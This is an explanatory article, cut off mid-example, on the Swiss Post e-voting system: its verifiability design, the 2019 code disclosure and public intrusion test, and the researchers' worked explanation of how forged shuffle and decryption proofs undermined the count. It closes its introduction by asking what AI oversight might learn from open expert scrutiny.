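# Switzerland's public tests of its e-voting system, and whether open expert scrutiny can earn public trust in AI oversight

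## What is the Swiss e-voting system, and why must outsiders be able to check it?

E-voting in Switzerland means voting over the internet, from a private computer or phone, in elections and referendums where most citizens vote on paper. Switzerland has offered it on a trial basis since 2004. According to the Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting* page, 15 cantons (the member states of the Swiss federation) have held more than 300 trials. Every canton with a licence today uses the system that Swiss Post, the national postal company, develops and runs. An earlier version went out of use in 2019, after researchers who had read its code showed that an insider could forge its proof that the votes were counted honestly. Swiss Post rebuilt the system, and trials resumed in 2023 under rules that require open code, rewards for reported flaws and recurring tests in which the public is invited to attack the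 system.

### Who runs it and who may use it

Swiss citizens vote up to four times a year. They cast an estimated 90 per cent or more of their votes by post, according to Swissinfo's *The ins and outs of postal voting in Switzerland* (2026). E-voting is an additional option alongside postal voting and polling stations.

The cantons run the ballots, including federal ones. Each canton decides whether to offer e-voting, obtains a system and is responsible for the result. The Federal Chancellery, the government's staff office, describes two stages of national approval in its *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022). The Federal Council, the national government, first grants a canton a basic licence covering several ballots, and the Chancellery then authorises e-voting for each ballot separately. For the independent examination, the Chancellery also commissions outside experts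 to review the system and the way Swiss Post, the cantons and the printing offices operate it, and it publishes their reports.

Scytl, a Spanish company that specialises in electronic voting, wrote the first version of Swiss Post's system, called sVote. Four cantons used sVote 1.0 from 2016. Version 2.1, which Swiss Post put forward in 2018, was meant to serve up to the whole electorate of any canton that wanted it. Swiss Post bought the rights to the source code in spring 2020, according to its *FAQ*, and its own team in Switzerland has developed the system since. A competing system from the Canton of Geneva closed in 2019, which left Swiss Post as the only supplier.

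Access to e-voting is deliberately limited. No canton may admit more than 30 per cent of its electorate, and the national ceiling is 10 per cent. Swiss citizens abroad and voters whose disability prevents them from voting unaided in secret do not count towards these limits. Blick's *Le vote électronique revient à Neuchâtel* put the number of people with access for the ballot of 29 November 2026 at about 222,000, or 3.95 per cent of the Swiss electorate. Far fewer people voted electronically. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported 9,755 electronic votes in Neuchâtel, from 19,115 registered users, and 16,740 in St Gallen. In Lucerne, which admits only its 7,072 voters abroad, about 1,850 used the system. Graubünden and Thurgau also offered e-voting. Basel-Stadt, the sixth canton with a licence, has suspended its trials since March 2026, when it could not decrypt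 2,048 electronic votes.

### The path of one vote

The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Concept de vote électronique* (2026) describes separate computers, none connected to the internet, for setting up the ballot, decrypting the votes and verifying the count. Staff carry files between them on USB sticks, and at least two people attend each step. The canton generates the voting cards and sends them as encrypted files to an outside printing office, which decrypts and prints them offline. The printer then hands the sealed envelopes to Swiss Post, which therefore both runs the voting servers and delivers the secret codes to voters.

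The sheet in the envelope holds a code to start the session, a different short code for each possible answer, a code to confirm the vote and a final one to acknowledge it. No two voters have the same set. The voter logs in, types the starting code and marks the answers. The browser encrypts the vote before it leaves the device. The key that could decrypt it is split among four separately run servers, called control components, which process the votes jointly. The system relies on at least one of them being honest, meaning that it follows its program.

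Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* how sVote 2.1 produced the return codes. Each possible answer has its own small prime number, *v*. The browser raises *v* to a secret power *a*, which belongs to that voter's card, and sends the result encrypted. The control components each hold a share of a second secret power, *b*, and together they turn the number into *v*^(*ab*), working modulo a prime 2,048 bits long. A hash of that number, a kind of digital fingerprint, unlocks one entry in a table that the canton prepared in advance. The entry is the code printed beside that answer on that voter's sheet.

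No single server knows *b*, so none can look up the code for an answer that the voter's device did not send. If malware on a phone changes a yes to a no, the voter receives the code for no and can see that it does not match the code printed for yes. The browser must also prove mathematically that the encrypted vote and the request for a code are for the same answer. Otherwise, malware could submit one vote and fetch the code for another.

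If the codes match, the voter types in the confirmation code, and the vote counts only after that. If they do not match, the voter can stop and vote on paper. Federal rules cap an attacker's chance of guessing a code at 0.1 per cent, so each code needs at least 1,000 possible values.

In Neuchâtel the electronic ballot box closes at noon on Saturday, and the count follows on Sunday morning. *Running the Race* (Haines, Pereira and Teague, 2022) describes the steps of the count. The system first discards unconfirmed ballots and keeps only the encrypted votes from the rest. Each of Swiss Post's control components in turn then puts the whole list into a new random order, re-encrypts every vote so that it looks different but has the same content, and removes one layer of encryption. The canton's own component does the last round offline, which makes the votes readable.

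This shuffling protects secrecy because nobody can trace a decrypted vote back to the person who cast it. It could also hide fraud, because once a server has reordered and disguised the votes, nobody can tell by looking whether it inserted false ones. Each component must therefore issue a shuffle proof, which shows mathematically that it reordered and re-encrypted the votes without changing any, and another proof that it decrypted them correctly. Auditors appointed under cantonal law check these proofs with a program called the verifier, before and after the canton's final decryption.

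### What a voter can check, and what only auditors check

An electronic vote counts properly only if the voter's device sends what the voter chose, the system records what the device sent, and the count includes what the system recorded. The return codes, which are printed on paper, cover the first two conditions by letting each voter check that the system recorded the intended vote. This is called individual verifiability. Under Article 5 of the Federal Chancellery's (2022) ordinance on electronic voting, a citizen who did not vote online can also ask for proof that nobody cast an electronic vote in their name.

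The third link depends on the proofs from the count. Researchers use "universal verifiability" to mean that these proofs establish a correct count even if every server is dishonest. The Swiss ordinance uses the term for a weaker guarantee, a proof that holds as long as at least one control component in each group works correctly. The Swiss legal standard, complete verifiability, combines this guarantee with individual verifiability.

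Voting schemes that meet the stricter standard usually publish all the encrypted votes and proofs on a public bulletin board, where anyone with the right software can repeat the check. The Swiss rule does not require such a board. Citizens check their own codes, and auditors check the count on everyone's behalf. The Chancellery's explanatory report says that voters should be able to assume that the auditors will point out irregularities, and the ordinance requires that others be able to observe the procedure.

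In Neuchâtel the members of the electoral commission act as auditors. They are deputies of the cantonal parliament, a state lawyer and the chancellor, who heads the canton's administration of the vote. The ordinance requires their verification software to be independent of and isolated from the rest of the system. They run it on an offline laptop, but Swiss Post wrote both the software and the system it checks. Swiss Post has released the verifier under an open-source licence and says it wants third parties to build their own. Neuchâtel also runs a cruder test alongside the cryptographic checks. Commission members cast votes into a control ballot box, record their choices, and compare them with the decrypted result.

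### Who has to be trusted

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about who behaves honestly.

| Part of the system | Who runs it | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voter's device | The voter | May tamper with the vote, but keeps it secret |
| Voting server | Swiss Post | May be entirely under an attacker's control |
| Set-up computer | The canton | Honest |
| Printing office | A contractor of the canton | Honest |
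| Control components | Swiss Post; the canton runs the last one in the shuffle | At least one in each group is honest |
| Auditors and their laptop | The canton | At least one auditor is honest, and the laptop works correctly |

The regulations call the parts that the design relies on "trustworthy", a word the Chancellery concedes may surprise. It means that cryptography does not protect these parts, so the canton has to protect them by other means. The printing office is the clearest example, because it sees every code on every sheet. Haines and colleagues point out in their study of sVote that a corrupt printer working with malware on voters' devices could show each voter exactly the expected codes, whatever vote the system had recorded, and nothing on the screen or the paper would reveal it. To guard against this, the canton uses locked-down machines, pairs of staff who watch each other,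 and a checklist.

Experts disagree with parts of this arrangement. In *Running the Race*, Haines and colleagues accept that printed codes involve a trade-off between ease of use and trust, and that no strictly better solution is known, but they consider some of the trust in the set-up stage unnecessary. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a revised protocol that reduces the damage a corrupt set-up computer could do. In *Auditing the Swiss Post E-voting System*, a review for the Chancellery, Ford (2022) raised concerns about how far the system splits trust between parties and how independent its auditors are.

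Vote secrecy has its own weak point. The voter's device must not leak the vote, but the program that encrypts it is downloaded from the voting server, which the design treats as hostile.

### Three ways of letting outsiders in

Anyone can watch officials count paper ballots, but very few people can judge a shuffle proof. Krips, Snetkov and colleagues observe that the general public has to rely on the statements of a few technical experts. It therefore matters who those experts are and whether anyone can contradict them. Official certification had not caught the flaws found in 2019. Haines and colleagues argue that where no law supports open analysis, the only people with an incentive to look for such flaws are those who would exploit them secretly.

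Swiss law now requires three measures. One is source disclosure, which means publishing the system's program code and specifications so that outsiders can examine them. Anyone may download the material anonymously, run the system at home, and discuss and quote what they find in the material. The Chancellery considers about six months before first use a suitable time to publish.

A public intrusion test is a period in which anyone may legally attack a copy of the live voting system and report what they find. The first ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. Certification already required an intrusion test by an accredited body. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that a public test was added because it brings in far more people. The organisers may exclude some methods, such as flooding the servers with traffic or tricking staff.

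A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of confirmed flaws, and Swiss Post pays up to 250,000 francs. Under the ordinance, the intrusion test is one part of the bounty programme, but the continuous part also covers errors in the code and documents. One condition for reporters is that, for flaws it rates high or critical, Swiss Post asks for up to 90 days to analyse a report before the finder publishes it.

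These methods catch different faults. Forging the shuffle proof in the 2019 system required no break-in, because the attacker would have been whoever ran a server. Hackers testing the system from outside for a month could have missed the flaw, which was found by people reading the code. But people reading the published code can't tell whether a server is badly configured, or whether the servers run that code at all. To confirm that the installed software matches the published version, the cantons appoint a specialist who, together with a cantonal representative, is present while it is built and installed.

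### Accepted, or rightly accepted

The Chancellery hopes that openness will improve both security and trust, but trust does not always depend on security. Postal voting is widely trusted in Switzerland, though it provides no cryptographic proof. After a local election in Vernier, near Geneva, in November 2025, handwriting experts found that 79 people had filled out 189 voter cards, yet confidence in the system largely held. Therese Pearce Laanela of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, told Swissinfo that trust can be "less about the workings of a system itself" than about people's relationship to it.

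Public legitimacy here means that citizens accept a system as rightful, whether or not they have good grounds for doing so. Voters in four cantons used sVote 1.0 for years, although it contained one of the weaknesses that researchers later exposed in its successor. Citizens may also reject a sound system because they cannot follow the proof or do not believe its assumptions. The Chancellery acknowledges in its explanatory report that the codes prove little or nothing to a voter who doubts the printing office or the control components.

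Has opening the system to expert scrutiny led Swiss citizens to accept e-voting, and has it given them good reason to? What could people designing AI oversight learn from the Swiss experience, given that most citizens are no better able to check how AI works?

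## What did Switzerland open to outsiders in 2019, and who found the flaws?

On 7 February 2019 Swiss Post put the code and specifications of sVote 2.1 online, and on 25 February it let outsiders attack a running copy of the system. According to electoralpractice.ch's *2019 developments in Swiss internet voting* (2019), the ultimate aim was to make e-voting an ordinary way of voting, and public examination was meant to confirm that the system was ready for this. A draft law was already out for consultation. Only one system was tested, because the Canton of Geneva had announced in November 2018 that it would give up its own.

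By the end of July, no canton still offered e-voting. The findings that contributed most to this came from three researchers who had not signed up to read the code or joined the public hacking test.

### The right to read, and the terms attached

Swiss Post had to publish its code because the Federal Chancellery had recently rewritten its ordinance on e-voting, number 161.116 in the federal law collection. *E-voting source code publication* (Driza Maurer, 2018) explained that the change turned publication from a good practice into a legal duty. In the passages Haines and colleagues quote, the ordinance required the code to be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet". It let anyone examine, modify, compile and run the code for "ideational" (roughly, non-commercial) purposes, and write and publish studies about it.

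Swiss Post and Scytl still owned the code, and they made access conditional on a contract. Under Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*, only individuals could register, and not if they were acting as employees or civil servants. Read literally, that shut out a university cryptographer studying the system as part of the job. Readers could not pass the code on, and they had to promise to do nothing intended to harm the reputation of the owners, the electoral authorities or any election. They also had to report any flaw through a confidential channel, and the two companies would decide "at their sole discretion" whether it needed correcting.

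The agreement repeated the ordinance's right to write and publish studies almost word for word, but restricted it. Nobody could publish a flaw until the owners had acknowledged the report and 45 days had passed since the last message with them about it. Each new message restarted the 45 days, and the owners could set a longer period. Even a reader who reported a flaw on the first day would have had to wait until about 24 March, the day the intrusion test ended, to publish it.

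Delays of this kind are common in computer security because they give the maker time to repair a fault before attackers learn of it. But in 2019 sVote 2.1 had never been used in a real vote, so secrecy had less to protect, and the authorities were about to decide whether to admit it. Tech Monitor (2019) reported that Sarah Jamie Lewis, who runs the non-profit Open Privacy Research Society, thought it unacceptable for the organisation that stood to benefit from running e-voting to decide what researchers could disclose, and when.

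Other critics held that the terms broke the ordinance. The steering committee's final report on the test, the Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), records their complaints that the agreement restricted the right to study and publish, and that the code was too hard to read and too thinly documented to meet the required standard. In *My Take on the Swiss E-voting System*, the programmer gijsvl described trying to follow the code and getting lost in a large project with nobody to ask. The Chancellery told Swiss Post to review and adapt the conditions. The final report concluded that Swiss Post had met most of the requirements for the test but needed to improve how it prepared and disclosed the code.

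### Copies without a contract

By mid-February, someone had posted the material elsewhere online with no terms attached. Cryptographers who had spent a few hours on it called the system a "convoluted maze", according to a Motherboard report quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Find Serious Problems With Switzerland's Online Voting System*. In a blog post, Swiss Post (2019) rejected the word "leaked". That was a fair objection, since anyone who accepted the agreement could read the code, but the people who read the copies had not agreed to any terms.

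In a statement of 22 February, Scytl (2019) argued that nobody could guarantee the authenticity of code from unofficial sources and said it would answer only comments made through the official channel. It attributed the criticisms mainly to "misunderstandings related to the cryptographic mechanisms" and said nobody had found a vulnerability in the protocols.

The worry about authenticity was reasonable but easy to settle. Lewis and two cryptographers, Olivier Pereira of UCLouvain in Belgium and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne, asked researchers with official access to confirm that their copy was genuine. The charge of misunderstanding was weaker. In a talk that October, *How Not To Secure An Election*, Lewis showed a reply from a Scytl employee who conceded that one of the system's checking routines left out a necessary step. The routine came from a general-purpose library,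 and Scytl had not yet removed the parts that the voting system did not need. Those leftover parts also support the complaint that the published code was hard to follow.

The three researchers began by breaking different pieces of the code and then joined forces. They decided not to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to contact Swiss Post only as a courtesy. According to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, they did so because the unofficial copy of the code let them publish without the risk of being silenced.

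### Four weeks of authorised attacks

The public intrusion test, which closed on 24 March, used a set-up identical to the planned live one, except that Swiss Post had switched off a filter that blocks suspicious internet addresses. The Confederation and the cantons hired SCRT, a security company in Lausanne, to register participants and judge their reports. Anyone who kept to the rules was safe from prosecution. Participants could get test voting cards and take part in a simulated federal ballot. Rewards ranged from CHF 100 for a small improvement to CHF 50,000 for a way to manipulate votes undetected, and were capped at CHF 150,000 in total.

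Participants could attack only Swiss Post's e-voting servers. The cantons' computers, the printing offices, Swiss Post's other services and voters' own devices were out of bounds. The rules also banned overloading the servers and tricking people with fake messages. These limits drew heavy criticism, and the Chancellery responded with fact sheets and a press briefing on the opening day. The critics had good reason to object, because the design assumes that the printing offices and the cantons' set-up computers are trustworthy.

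According to the Chancellery's final report, 3,186 people registered for the test, from 137 countries by their own account. Of these, 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 people requested voting cards and 80 submitted a total of 173 findings. SCRT accepted 16 findings, all at the lowest level, a breach of best practice. They included an outdated web framework and weak encryption settings, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*. Swiss Post paid CHF 2,000 in total. Nobody broke into the system, changed a vote or found out how anyone had voted.

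SCRT was satisfied with the exercise but conceded a serious limit in its report, which PortSwigger quotes. Participants had very little chance to test whether someone could corrupt votes or break their secrecy on the servers, because they had no direct access to the back end. SCRT also thought that overlap with the source code programme had confused people and probably made the test somewhat less credible.

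### The people who read the documents

On 12 March, while the test was still running, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) released *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* ("this is not a proof"). The report showed that a server could hold a trapdoor to its own commitments, change votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed every check. It included forged examples so that others could confirm the result. The three had arranged the timing with the Chancellery and Swiss Post, so the public learned of the flaw without the 45-day wait, while an Australian state was running an election on related software.

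Two other cryptographers, Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences, had independently found the same flaw. At least three separate efforts found it soon after publication, which suggests that the right specialist did not need long.

SocietyByte's *Vulnerabilities discovered in Swiss Post's e-voting system* sets out the view of Haenni's group at Bern. The group argued that the serious flaws were already apparent in the system's specification, and that the source code and the intrusion test had played a subordinate role. According to the group, certification let the flaws through because the certifiers still worked under older rules. Research published at the end of 2018 had shown that a specification must define each verification step before experts can tell whether the checking is complete, but the older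 rules did not require this.

The paper that Haines later wrote with the trio supports the Bern group on the main point. The specification described the insecure procedure, and the document for auditors did not tell them to check for it. The code still mattered because the researchers could use it to run forged proofs through the system's own checks and see them accepted, which made it hard for Scytl to blame misunderstandings. The code also showed what the software actually did. Scytl later explained that the code already contained a safe routine for generating the numbers behind the commitments, but Haines and colleagues point out that no official audit they knew of had noticed that the system was not using it.

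By 29 March, Swiss Post had sorted the reports from both exercises. Its figures, and the payment amounts that the Chancellery and Lewis report, show how different the results were.

| | Public intrusion test | Reading the code and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 173 | 84 |
| Accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Rated critical | 0 | 3 |
| Money paid | CHF 2,000 in all | CHF 5,000 to Lewis, Pereira and Teague |

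The test offered up to CHF 50,000 for showing how to manipulate votes without detection. The trio had done this from the documents, without attacking the copy of the system on the test servers, so their finding fell outside the rules.

### From a patch to a withdrawal

Swiss Post first responded to the shuffle flaw by announcing, in its 12 March statement *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, that Scytl had already corrected the code and that the change would go into the next regular release. It added that the error had been found in 2017 but that Scytl had not fully corrected it then. Scytl (2019) disputed this two days later, and Lewis (2019) wrote that the two companies seemed to contradict each other and that neither had given a valid explanation.

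The Federal Chancellery took a more serious view on the same day. In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), it said that the system did not meet the legal requirements and promised to review its own certification and authorisation procedures. The flaw did not affect the older version, sVote 1.0, but only because that version lacked universal verifiability.

That reassurance lasted 17 days. The trio reported a second flaw, in the proofs that servers had decrypted votes correctly, and then a third, in individual verifiability. A manipulated voting device could send in a nonsense vote and still obtain the return codes the voter expected. This third flaw was also in sVote 1.0, the version that Basel-Stadt, Fribourg, Neuchâtel and Thurgau were using for real ballots. On 29 March Swiss Post withdrew its system from the vote of 19 May. The Federal Chancellery (2019) called the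 decision logical and cleared the six cantons that used Geneva's system to go ahead. Swissinfo reported that the Organisation of the Swiss Abroad, whose members depend most on voting online, called the withdrawal a "denial of the democratic rights of the Swiss Abroad".

### "Ballot box not hacked"

Swiss Post announced the withdrawal under the headline *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). Both statements were accurate, but together they were more reassuring than the evidence justified.

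The first half rested on the intrusion test. Swiss Post wrote that around 3,200 international IT experts had "inflicted targeted attacks" on the system, but that was the number of people who had registered. About a third as many had logged in, and the Chancellery assumed that some participants were simply interested citizens. Swiss Post also counted failed attempts to overload the servers in the system's favour, although the rules had banned such attacks. The test showed only that a modest number of outsiders, using the permitted methods, failed to break in within four weeks. Swiss Post's spokeswoman had said in February that the test was not meant to audit the code or to prove the system secure, according to Packt, a technology publisher that relayed the Motherboard report.

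The Bern group had traced the other problem to the system's design, though the phrase "errors in the source code" made it sound like a programming mistake. Because of the flaw, the system could not prove that the count was honest. Swiss Post had compared universal verifiability to a recount of paper ballots. By that comparison, whoever ran one of the servers could have rigged the recount. Swiss Post stressed that an attacker would need control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. According to Snip's *Researchers Find Flaw In Swiss Internet Voting, With Global implications*, Lewis replied that insiders were exactly what the government should fear. Lewis had the stronger argument, because the proofs exist to protect voters from the people who run the system.

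Swiss Post also made a stronger claim than the Chancellery about past elections. It ruled out any manipulation of earlier votes, because exploiting the flaw in sVote 1.0 would have produced invalid votes that show up at decryption. The Chancellery said only that it had no indication of manipulation. Haines and colleagues agree that the attack they built would have left invalid votes, so Swiss Post's reasoning holds for that attack, but it does not cover every way someone might have exploited the same weakness.

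Many citizens also heard the wrong account of who had found the flaws. The Chancellery's release of 12 March credited "testers" working during the intrusion test. Swissinfo's headline, *Hackers uncover 'significant' flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*, credited hackers, and SwissCommunity's *E-voting currently on hold* (2019) called the trial a success in which "test participants" discovered serious flaws. A reader could easily conclude that inviting hackers had worked as planned. The final report in August corrected this account, stating that all three serious flaws were found outside the test. It called the reports on the code the most valuable and recommended considering rewards for people who study code and documents. The committee also supposed that publicity for the hacking contest had drawn more people to the code, which is plausible, but it offered no evidence.

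### No system left

Geneva shut down its system in June, effective immediately. That month the Federal Council also postponed making e-voting a regular voting channel. According to Open Privacy, the council cited the researchers' disclosures as a reason. In July Swiss Post permanently withdrew sVote 1.0, leaving it with no system to offer for the October federal elections. It kept the newer version and planned to offer the cantons a corrected one for trials from 2020.

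The Federal Chancellery meanwhile commissioned outside reviews of sVote 1.0, which it lists in *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. The security firm Oneconsult examined Swiss Post's operations. Haenni and two colleagues from Bern analysed how the cryptography had been implemented. Teague and Pereira, who had refused to sign Swiss Post's terms, reviewed the protocol.

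## What was wrong with the proof of an honest count?

The count in sVote 2.1 relied on the servers' proofs of shuffling and decryption, and the return codes relied on a proof from the voter's device. Between 12 and 29 March 2019, Lewis and colleagues showed that a cheater could forge all three. The methods behind the proofs came from published research and were sound, but Scytl had used them in ways that broke the conditions they depend on.

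### What a shuffle has to prove

To encrypt a vote, the voter's device takes the prime number *m* that stands for the chosen answer, picks a random number *s* and works out a pair of numbers:

(g^s, m × P^s)

Here *g* and *P* are public, and *P* equals g^k, where *k* is a secret key that the servers hold in shares. Anyone with the whole of *k* could raise the first number to the power *k*, which gives P^s, and divide the second number by that to get *m* back. The two numbers look random to everyone else.

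A server can disguise an encrypted vote without decrypting it. It picks another random number *t* and multiplies the first number by g^t and the second by P^t. Exponents add, so the result is (g^(s+t), m × P^(s+t)), which encrypts the same *m* with a different random number. This is equivalent to multiplying the encrypted vote by an encryption of 1.

The shuffle proof has to show that the server only disguised and reordered the votes, without revealing the new order. sVote used a method that the cryptographers Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth published in 2012. In simplified form it works like this:

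1. The server chooses the new order and puts it in a commitment, a sealed value that its maker should be unable to change later.
2. It then receives a random number *x* that it could not have predicted. The incoming votes get the weights x, x², x³ and so on. The server commits to these weights too, arranged in the new order.
3. It proves that the sealed weights are the right ones, in the order it chose at the start.
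4. It proves that the outgoing votes, with the sealed weights, balance the incoming votes with theirs.

To test the balance, a checker raises each vote to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The results for the same answer are powers of the same prime, so multiplying them adds their weights, and the product reflects the total weight behind each answer. The checker does this under encryption, so nobody sees the totals. A server that had swapped a vote would get different totals, and it could not make them match because it fixed the outgoing votes before it knew *x*.

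### A seal that its maker could reopen

The test works only if the server has to use the same weights for the balance as it has just proved correct. The commitment is there to force this. To commit to a list of numbers a₁ to aₙ, the server picks a random number *r* and calculates

com(a; r) = H^r × G₁^a₁ × G₂^a₂ × … × Gₙ^aₙ

H and the Gs are fixed public numbers called generators. The random *r* hides the list. To open the commitment, the server would reveal the list and *r* so that anyone could redo the sum. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

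Suppose that someone knows how the generators are related, that is, knows numbers e₁ to eₙ for which G₁ = H^e₁, G₂ = H^e₂ and so on. The whole commitment then collapses into a single power of H:

com(a; r) = H^(r + e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + eₙaₙ)

Only the total in the exponent matters. The person can replace the list with any other list b₁ to bₙ and adjust *r* to restore the total:

r′ = r + e₁(a₁ − b₁) + e₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + eₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

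The numbers e₁ to eₙ are a trapdoor: secret knowledge that lets its holder open a commitment to a different value.

Small numbers show the effect. Modulo 23, the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat, so exponents matter only modulo 11. Let H = 2, G₁ = 8 and G₂ = 9. Since 8 is 2³ and 9 is the remainder of 2⁵, the trapdoor is e₁ = 3 and e₂ = 5. The commitment to the list (1, 2) with r = 4 is

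2⁴ × 8¹ × 9² = 10,368, which leaves the remainder 18.

The holder of the trapdoor now wants to have committed to (2, 1). The formula gives r′ = 4 + 3(1 − 2) + 5(2 − 1) = 6, and

2⁶ × 8² × 9¹ = 36,864, which also leaves 18.

Someone checking the seal gets 18 both times and cannot tell which list the maker started with.

With a prime as small as 23, anyone can find e₁ by trying eleven exponents. The prime in sVote had 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and the method's security depends on the assumption that nobody can find the exponents at that size. Bayer and Groth called the commitment "computationally binding under the discrete logarithm assumption". Lewis and colleagues thought this wording could lead a newcomer to miss that the commitment binds only people who don't know the trapdoor.

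In sVote, each shuffling server made its own generators. The routine picked a random exponent, raised the public number *g* to that power and returned the result, so the program held the secret exponent each time it made a generator. It made H in the same way, so a single division gives e₁. The seal depended on the program erasing the exponent from memory afterwards, and a dishonest operator could have kept it.

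The server produced no evidence of how it had made its generators, which would have looked perfectly random with or without a trapdoor. Lewis and colleagues concluded that no change to the checks on the count could reveal whether someone had used the trapdoor. The only fix was to make the generators differently, with evidence that auditors could check.

### Four ballots, one swapped

Their report uses an example election with four ballots. Two are for candidate A and one is for candidate B. The fourth stays sealed, and the attacker does not know that it is for a third candidate, C. The attacker runs the first shuffling server and wants B to win. To keep the example simple, the server leaves the order of the list unchanged. If the random number *x* is 3, the weights are 3, 9, 27 and 81.

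| Place in the list | Vote received | Vote passed on | Correct weight | Weight used to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | A | B | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | B | B | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | C | C | 81 | 81 |

The weights on the incoming votes add up to 12 for A, 27 for B and 81 for C. With the correct weights, the outgoing votes add up to 3 for A and 36 for B, so the test fails. With the weights in the last column, the totals are again 12, 27 and 81, and the test passes. The second place in the list now has a weight of zero, so whatever vote is there has no effect on the test. That vote still counts in the election, and B beats A by two votes to one.

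The server commits to the correct weights and proves that they are correct. The operator uses the trapdoor only in the balance test, to treat the same commitment as if it held the false weights. For example, in arithmetic modulo 23, sealing the pair (3, 9) with r = 5 gives 16, and so does sealing (12, 0) with r′ = 1.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague did this with the real software. In files they published with the report, the server receives votes encoded as 2, 2, 3 and 7 and passes on 2, 3, 3 and 7. Anyone with a copy of the code could load the files, run the code's own test routine and see the proof pass. One version used random values, as a real election would, and another set them all to zero so that a reader could see the swap directly. The demonstration used a prime of only 44 digits, but a larger one would not have stopped the attack, because the cheater already has the trapdoor and doesn't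 need to search for it.

### What each attack needed

Besides control of the first server, the four-ballot attack requires the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt the votes the server tampers with. The balance test covers those numbers as well as the votes, so the cheater has to make up any difference in both. The numbers for untouched votes cancel out. An attacker could get the needed numbers through malware on voters' devices, or because the devices generate predictable random numbers, a weakness that Lewis and colleagues note had affected Norway's internet voting system.

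The attacker must also know the random numbers behind more votes than there are answers that received votes, because one place in the list for each answer has to carry that answer's combined weight. The attacker can replace the votes in the other places. Someone who knew the numbers for 1,000 votes on a question with the answers yes, no and blank could therefore replace 997 of those votes.

The other attack uses the last server and needs no leak from voters' devices. Before shuffling the list it receives, the last server can carry out the final decryption and read the votes. It then multiplies the votes by an encryption of some number other than 1 and uses the trapdoor to hide the difference. In the published files the multiplier is 2, and the votes 3, 3, 7 and 7 become 6, 6, 14 and 14. sVote represented each choice as a prime and encoded several choices on one ballot as the product of their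 primes, so every ballot gains a vote for the candidate whose prime is 2.

This works only if voters may choose several candidates and one candidate's prime equals the public number *g*, which was 2. The specification allowed that, and Lewis and colleagues thought it plausible because the system ran more efficiently with small primes. Haines and colleagues later studied ballots with a single choice, where their attack required a stronger condition. Someone must have rigged the large prime so that a known multiplier turns yes into no. They found such a prime, of the full 2,048 bits, that met all the specification's rules. Without either condition, the last server could still have scrambled ballots with unwanted votes to make them invalid.

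The flaw could in principle let someone replace all the legitimate ballots, as Motherboard reported, but only if these conditions held for every ballot.

### Was it enough that only insiders could cheat?

Swiss Post said in its defence that an attacker would have needed its infrastructure and several insiders. This described the attacks fairly, since all of them required control of a server and the four-ballot attack also required leaked random numbers.

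Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who had read the report but not taken part in the research, told Motherboard that the design was supposed to make trust in the infrastructure unnecessary. Swiss Post was now asking people to rely on its servers being hard to hack.

The Swiss legal standard supports Green. It assumes that as few as one component may be honest, so with four shuffling servers the proof had to hold even if three were dishonest. In the published attacks, one dishonest server was enough. The three honest servers would have shuffled the altered votes correctly and proved it. Scytl's security document also assumed that attackers might control voters' devices, so Swiss Post could not treat a leak from a device as an unlikely extra condition for an attack. Haines and colleagues add that the same company had written the software for the devices and the servers,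 and that the same authority ran both.

None of this shows that anyone planned to cheat. Lewis and colleagues found the error consistent with well-intentioned people implementing a complex method they did not fully understand. They also pointed out that someone planting a weakness would choose one that looked like an accident, and said they had no evidence either way.

### Choosing the claim after the challenge

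The second flaw was in the proof of decryption. To remove its layer of encryption, a server raises *C*, the first number of an encrypted vote, to the power of its secret key *k*. It must then prove that the result, *D*, is C^k, without revealing *k*. Outsiders know only the public key P = g^k.

In the original form of such a proof, the prover states the claim and sends two opening numbers, and the checker replies with a random challenge that the prover must answer. A prover whose claim is false can prepare an answer to one particular challenge, but will almost certainly get a different one. In an election nobody is there to issue a challenge, so the software generates it by feeding the opening numbers into a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint that also unlocks the return codes. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transform. Hashing only the opening numbers is safe if the prover cannot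 choose the claim freely. Otherwise the hash must also cover the whole claim, so that any change to the claim changes the challenge.

In sVote the hash covered *P*, *D* and the opening numbers but left out *C*, so a cheater could calculate the challenge first and then choose *C* to fit it.

Modulo 23, with g = 2 and the secret key k = 7, the public key *P* is 13. A cheating server could proceed as follows:

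1. It picks the opening numbers 8 (which is 2³) and 9, and claims that D = 2.
2. It feeds 13, 2, 8 and 9 into the hash. Suppose the challenge comes out as 2.
3. It calculates the answer in the normal way: 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. It looks for a *C* that satisfies the remaining check, C⁶ = 9 × D², and finds C = 8.

An auditor then checks that 2⁶ and 8 × 13² leave the same remainder, which is 18, and that 8⁶ and 9 × 2² also leave the same remainder, which is 13. The proof passes both checks, but its claim that 8⁷ leaves 2 is false, because 8⁷ leaves 12. If the full encrypted vote is the pair (8, 13), it is a vote for answer 3, because 12 × 3 leaves 13. The false value turns that vote into 18, because 2 × 18 also leaves 13, and 18 need not stand for any answer.

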